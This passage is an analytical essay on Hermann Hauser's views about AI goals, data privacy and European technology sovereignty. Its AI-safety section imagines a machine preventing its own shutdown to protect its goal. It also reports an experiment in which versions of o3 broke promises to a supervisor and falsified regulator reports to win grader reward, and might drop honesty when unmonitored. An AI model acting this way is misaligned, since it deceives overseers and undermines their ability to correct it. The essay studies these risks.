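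For example, YouTube's recommendation software aimed to maximise viewing time (Quanta Magazine, 2020). Suppose you search for how to fix a dripping tap. One video shows you in 4 minutes, and you fix the tap. Another takes 12 minutes to get to the point, and half its viewers go on to watch 40 minutes of plumbing disasters. The first video brings in 4 minutes of viewing time and the second an average of 32, so software that learns from viewing time will recommend the second. This can waste your evening without any ill intent, because viewing time doesn't measure whether you fixed the tap.

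Choosing a different goal may only replace one problem with another. YouTube had switched to viewing time in 2012 partly because its earlier measure, the number of views, rewarded misleading titles and pictures.

But YouTube could switch, which points to a gap in the argument. Even Midas could undo his mistake in Ovid's version, where Bacchus lets him wash the gift away in a river. A badly stated goal is a nuisance if people notice the harm and can correct it. It becomes a catastrophe only if nobody can undo the damage or the machine can stop people from correcting it. The genie problem alone doesn't show that either would happen. Hauser needs superintelligence for that part of the argument, and he says little in his published remarks about how it would happen.

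### Working out what people mean

One remedy is for the machine to work out what people mean instead of following their instructions literally. Hauser doesn't explain in his published talks how a machine would do this. Russell proposes that instead of building goals into computers, we program them to figure out our goals by observing how we behave, according to the page for his Mindscape podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*.

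A machine that is unsure of our goals has a reason to consult us. Suppose you ask a digital assistant to clear your afternoon, and it considers cancelling your dentist's appointment. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that you want this. Cancelling is worth 10 points to you if you do and minus 10 if you don't.

- Cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average.
- Leaving the appointment alone is worth 0.
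- Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, less the small bother of the question, because you will say no whenever cancelling would be a mistake.

So the assistant should ask. It should also let you switch it off, because your reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood you. An assistant that was certain of your wishes would gain nothing by asking and would have no such reason to accept correction.

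But behaviour is poor evidence of what people want. YouTube already tried to infer what people like from how long they watched. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may wish the software had stopped suggesting them at eleven. The machine would have to distinguish people's real wishes from their lapses, which people often can't do for themselves.

### Whose goals?

At CogX, Hauser also said that humanity lacks "a common way of working out among ourselves what our goals are". This difficulty would remain even if machines understood each of us perfectly, and he called it the key problem for the next 20 to 30 years.

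Voting, the obvious candidate, doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose three people rank three goals for a machine:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Growth | Climate | Health |
| Ben | Climate | Health | Growth |
| Clara | Health | Growth | Climate |

Anna and Clara prefer growth to climate, Anna and Ben prefer climate to health, and Ben and Clara prefer health to growth. Whichever goal the machine pursues, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

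In his 2018 Vienna keynote, Munich Startup reported, Hauser recommended the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. They were a sensible choice because every UN member had adopted them in 2015. But they include growth, climate and health without ranking them, so a machine would still have to decide what to do when they conflict. A machine could also take the goals too literally. One target is to end extreme poverty, which the UN's text measured as living on less than $1.25 a day, and a machine could bring everyone up to $1.26 and stop. The goals also no longer have every member's support, since the United States told the UN General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected them.

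Hauser may be asking for more than we need, though. Doctors and lawyers serve their clients without first deciding what humanity's goals should be, and the law limits what they may do to other people for a client. Many separate AI systems could serve different people in the same way. The problem he raises becomes urgent if a single system, or whoever controls it, can impose one set of goals on everyone.

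### Does a dangerous machine need self-interest?

Pagel (2015), an evolutionary biologist at Reading University, argued in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that people who fear intelligent machines confuse intelligence with aspiration. He thought that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce. Evolution gave it to us, but computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". Machines might become self-interested, he allowed, if they had to compete for electricity or fuel and could change their own behaviour, but people would have to start this process.

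Pagel is right that intelligence doesn't bring hatred or ambition with it. But the genie problem can arise without them, and it starts from his own premise that a machine has no goals until somebody gives it some. The Future of Life Institute (2017), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A machine could do harm while pursuing its goal, just as people building a hydroelectric dam might flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

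A goal can also give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct. A far more capable version of the video software might be able to plan ahead and act outside YouTube. It couldn't add any more viewing time if the engineers switched it off, so stopping them would serve its goal. Pagel's argument about evolution doesn't rule this out. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems would make such plans.

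### A test of what models pursue

The Future of Life Institute distinguishes making an AI learn our goals from making it adopt them. The genie problem is mainly about learning, since a machine can't learn a goal that we have described badly. But a machine might learn what its developers want and still do something else. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an experiment on this second problem.

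In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. A model that aims for a high score is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers intend, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

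The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that required a restricted tool. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
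|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The later version may simply have paid more attention to anything it had read in the documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When neither authority was the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. The team also trained three models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified that authority each time.

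This narrow set of tests gives some support to Hauser's worry. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried, o3 is not a superintelligence, and a version without safety training may behave worse than the one customers use. But the grader's score corresponds to the wish here, and the late version usually pursued that score even when the documents had taught it that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

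This is a problem for the remedy of having machines work out what we mean, because this model already had the information and still broke its promise. The 9 per cent figure looks more reassuring, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that is honest only because it expects to be graded on honesty might stop being honest once it realises that nobody is monitoring it.

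## Who does he think should control the data and the technology?

Hauser thinks people should decide what data companies collect about them, and researchers should be able to use public data once it is anonymous. On technology, he mainly worries that Europe relies on suppliers that a foreign government could order to stop selling.

### Personal and public data

In the 2018 interview in Androsch and colleagues' yearbook, Hauser called the business models of Google and Facebook unfair. Both give people a free service in return for their data. He seems to have objected less to the exchange than to the companies never having clearly explained it, so most people didn't know their data mattered. That spring, news had broken that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Hauser praised GDPR, Europe's new data-protection law, because it would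 let people consciously choose what data to share.

But he didn't want the rules to shut out researchers. Austria was debating whether to open government registers to them, and he was in favour as long as the data were anonymous. He gave the example of city traffic, where a planner needs to know that a car was on a certain road at a certain time, but not whose car it was.

The example works because the planner only needs totals. Many studies have to follow the same person over time, and for those, removing the names isn't enough. If a nameless record shows someone leaving the same house every morning and parking at the same office, a neighbour could probably tell whose it is. De Montjoye and three colleagues measured the problem in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using the phone records of 1.5 million people. Four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per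 cent of them. Someone who knew four places you had been, and when, could usually find your record and see where else you had gone.

Hauser's hopes for health data face this difficulty because he wanted to combine round-the-clock body readings with genetic data, and a genome identifies a person better than a name does. His condition allows the use of truly anonymous data, which GDPR never restricted, but it doesn't settle how to treat records that someone could still trace to a person, which GDPR does cover.

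One practical answer is to keep the records in one place and let researchers work on them there. Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, has done this since 2022. Approved institutions analyse register data on its system and take away only the results.

### Would regulation hold AI back?

Hauser thought strict data rules would not stop AI, because of its productivity gains. He said there would be problems, like the one Facebook had just had, but that people would solve them. He also said that the better a system is regulated, the better its data will be.

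He didn't explain why. Perhaps people give more accurate information to organisations they trust, and GDPR gives them the right to correct mistakes. But asking for consent can also make data worse. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 have an illness, and 80 per cent of the healthy agree to share their records but only 40 per cent of the ill do, researchers get records from 720 healthy people and 40 ill people. They would conclude that about 5 per cent of the town is ill, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

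He was right that regulation would not stop AI. Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there in spring 2023, but it returned within about a month, after OpenAI added privacy notices and a way to opt out. Companies trained large language models mostly on text from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote it. This resembles what Hauser had called unfair, though no comment by him on it has been found.

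No statement by Hauser has been found on the EU's AI Act, British AI policy or rules for the most advanced models. His praise for GDPR is a poor guide to what he would say about them, because GDPR covers personal data, while rules for advanced models mostly concern what a system can do.

### Rich companies and China's lead

The Alpbach interviewer asked Hauser whether new ideas in AI still pass from universities to start-ups and then to big industry. He said no, because the largest American technology companies could afford to work like universities themselves. The interviewer was reminded of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Hauser agreed, and said it was a real pity that Bell Labs had closed. (A much smaller version survives as part of Nokia.)

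By 2021 he was less happy about the companies' size and argued that governments had no alternative to breaking them up, since the companies kept buying every successful business in their field. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view, because Bell Labs could afford its research thanks to AT&T's monopoly, and it shrank after the American government broke AT&T up in 1984.

Hauser also said in 2018 that China was the leading AI nation, ahead of the United States. He thought one of its advantages was that the Chinese authorities had far fewer scruples about using data. Investment figures gave the ranking some support. Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2017, against 38 per cent for American ones, according to the research firm CB Insights.

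It is wrong as a description of late 2026. The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese models are some months behind, though they lead among models that anyone can download and run. Europe is well behind both countries. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe.

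Like the ranking, his reason for it has not held up well. Large language models learn mainly from text that companies in any country can collect, so loose privacy rules were less of an advantage than he expected. Chips mattered more, and the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022.

### Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm

Hauser had objected to foreign ownership of Arm before Nvidia was involved. When SoftBank bought the company in 2016, he wrote in a letter to The Times that its loss of independence was "a loss to the UK". His firm republished the letter as *The sale of British tech firms to foreign buyers* (2016).

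In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, and Hauser called it "an absolute disaster for Cambridge, the U.K., and Europe". *Why Nvidia's purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector* (Kahn, 2020) reports that he expected Nvidia to move Arm's headquarters to America and thought the sale would destroy Arm's business, which depended on licensing designs to companies that compete with one another. Nvidia was one of those competitors, and as Arm's owner it could raise the others' fees or keep the newest designs from them. In an open letter he called Arm "the Switzerland of the semiconductor industry", as Pratty (2020) reported in *Cofounder warns Arm takeover by Nvidia would be a "disaster"*.

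His remaining objection was about sovereignty. British companies would need American permission to export products containing Arm's designs, he said, so the White House rather than Downing Street would make the decision. Simon Segars, then Arm's chief executive, replied that American export rules depend on where a technology was designed, not who owns it, and that most of Arm's technology was designed outside the United States.

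Later events suggest that Hauser worried too much about the nationality of Arm's owner. In December 2022, when Arm was still Japanese-owned, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected the American and British governments to refuse licences.

Hauser asked the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to block the sale of Arm unless Nvidia guaranteed jobs in Cambridge and gave itself no special access to Arm's technology. He also wanted British companies to have an exemption from American export controls that only the American government could have granted.

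Regulators took up the argument about competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began an in-depth investigation in November 2021, according to its *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022.

That kept Nvidia from owning Arm, but it didn't return Arm to British ownership. SoftBank listed it on Nasdaq in New York in 2023 and kept about 90 per cent of the shares. Hauser told a London conference in June 2026 that British fund managers had laughed at the chance to invest at a valuation of $50 billion (Computer Weekly, *SXSW 26*, 2026). By the time of the conference, Arm was worth $410 billion. It had also begun to sell its own chips, so it is no longer quite the neutral supplier he wanted to protect.

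### Three questions about sovereignty

Hauser turned the Arm dispute into a general test in a 2021 article for Project Syndicate, *The struggle for technology sovereignty in Europe*. A country, or a group of countries, should ask itself:

1. Do we produce the technologies we need?
2. If not, can we get them from a number of sources?
3. If not, do we have guaranteed access for more than five years to the few suppliers, typically all in the US or China?

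Hauser argued that a country that answers no to every question can be coerced as severely as by military force. He imagined an American admiral making a demand of Britain with his fleet in the English Channel, which would cause an outcry. Yet in 2020, he wrote, the US secretary of state pressed Britain to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, hinting that America might otherwise stop sharing intelligence, and the public hardly noticed.

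If the test is applied to the most advanced AI models, the answer on production is no. Europe produces AI models, notably those of the French company Mistral, but not the strongest ones.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are three suppliers, but they could be counted as one source because they all answer to the US government. In June 2026, days before a G7 summit, the US tightened access to Anthropic's top models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. Access therefore isn't guaranteed for five years, since it can stop without warning for nearly three weeks.

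Chinese models complicate this result. Once a European company has downloaded one, nobody can switch it off from abroad. But the copy doesn't improve, the company still needs chips to run it, and the best Chinese models are weaker than the best American ones. So Europe can get good models from several sources, but the best only from the United States. Whether Europe passes Hauser's test depends on whether it needs the best models, and the test doesn't cover that question.

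He was much gloomier about Britain's prospects on its own. He told a Bloomberg conference that there was "no chance in hell" of the country becoming technologically sovereign, according to The Register's *Arm founder says the UK has no chance of tech sovereignty* (2022). In his 2021 article, he had concluded that Britain's only rational choice was to work with the EU, and proposed a joint fund of €100 billion.

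### Reciprocity

Hauser wants regions to depend on one another rather than each make everything for itself, so that none can safely cut off another. In 2021 he suggested that Europe help China with chips in return for Chinese-built factories in Europe and a share in the resulting designs. He said a similar approach had worked with Japanese carmakers.

There is evidence that mutual dependence restrains governments. In May 2025 the United States stopped sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the ban about five weeks later as part of a truce in which China eased its limits on exporting rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The episode also counts against Hauser's 2021 prediction that China would "rapidly" end its dependence on American chip technology.

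His proposal about factories looks riskier, because a factory in Europe doesn't help much if its chips are packaged somewhere else. Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, already had factories in Europe when the Dutch government took control of it in autumn 2025. But the company sent most of its chips to China for packaging. China blocked their export, and carmakers began to run short of parts that cost a few cents each.

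### Money for European companies

In 2018 Hauser chaired a group of innovators that advised on the European Innovation Council (EIC), the EU's programme for funding new technology companies. He said Europe had about a quarter as much venture capital per person as America. His 2019 slides list the group's 15 members, including founders of Wise and Web Summit, and some of its proposals. The group wanted the EU to merge its many schemes into a few awards, and to let one company receive grants, loans and equity investment. A grant can pay for a prototype that no investor would risk money on, and equity investment can then pay for production. The EIC now combines grants with equity investment, though its budget of about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 averages less than the €2 billion a year he mentioned.

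The EU has since planned a €5 billion Scale-Up Europe Fund for larger companies, which Hauser hopes will grow to €20 billion and perhaps eventually €100 billion. At the June 2026 conference he said he had been involved in 12 unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion) and that "every one of them ended up in the US". If he counts Graphcore among the 12, it is an exception, because it has a Japanese owner and stayed in Bristol.

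Hauser said money is only part of the problem. A start-up in Silicon Valley can hire someone who runs a billion-dollar division at Apple or Google. Managers at Rolls-Royce or Mercedes wouldn't consider joining a start-up, he said, and their notice periods keep them from leaving for six months or a year.

Hauser has a financial interest in this. Amadeus invests in European start-ups, and a large public fund that buys into growing companies raises the price of the shares that earlier investors hold. When he told the conference that European venture capital now gives better returns than American, he was also advertising his own business. *Leading tech investor Hermann Hauser says Europe's approach to technology sovereignty* (2022), Science Business' report on one of his sovereignty talks, includes an editor's note disclosing that he owns shares in the outlet. His interests don't make him wrong,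 and he knows the problem well after watching a dozen companies leave, but they are a reason to look for other evidence before spending €100 billion.

### "A technology colony of the U.S."

In the 2022 talk Hauser warned of "technology colonialism". In August 2026 he said on CNBC's podcast that Europe should keep its partnership with America but should not become "a technology colony of the U.S.", according to The Next Web. He was worried about technologies ranging from AI models to chip-design software.

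The first objection to Hauser's view is that developing an AI model costs about the same however many people use it, so a company with fewer users must recover more from each. If a model costs €10 billion, an American company with 500 million users needs €20 from each to cover it, while a European one with 100 million needs €100. It is also hard for governments to buy a place in such an industry. Germany promised Intel about €10 billion towards a chip factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025. The EU wants a 20 per cent share of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7 per cent.

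A European supplier can still be worth having as insurance. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that America cuts Europe off, and this would cost Europe €100 billion, the expected loss is €5 billion a year. A €10 billion model that prevents the loss is worth building if it stays useful for three years, but not if it is out of date after one, unless its users pay for most of it. AI models go out of date quickly, so this argument supports Hauser's case better for chip factories and design software than for models.

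Trade with allies also brings benefits that Europe could lose. An analysis published by the European Commission (2024) describes a tension between sovereignty policy and Europe's long-held commitment to open exchange in science and technology. Europe has some power of its own, since the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Hauser could accept much of this. His test allows imports from several countries. *Technology sovereignty*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, uses a similar definition, which rules out "one-sided structural dependency" but not trade. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Puel (2026) also looks for a middle way between total sovereignty and becoming a vassal. It is harder to decide which technologies to pay for, and Hauser's lists tend to be long. In 2021 he wanted alternatives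 to Chinese manufacturing and to American designs, digital services and payment systems.

### What governments have done

The EU announced in February 2025 that it would seek €20 billion for very large AI data centres. These would make Europe less reliant on American cloud companies, but probably not on Nvidia, whose chips most such centres use. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a second Chips Act and restrictions on American cloud providers handling sensitive government data. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager called for Europe to go further and hold 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026).

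Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. An earlier government had sorted technologies by whether Britain should own, collaborate on or just have access to them, which is close to Hauser's three questions. The present government has relied more on leverage, reasoning that other countries won't cut Britain off if it leads in something they need. Hauser argued much the same in 2020, when he wrote that Britain needed "its own trade weapons to bargain with" and that Arm was one.

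In July 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised this approach in *Science diplomacy* (2026). They used the restrictions on Anthropic's models to show how exposed Britain was, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. They warned that British scientists could lose access to AI "at a whim" and asked for an overall plan, Times Higher Education reported in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).
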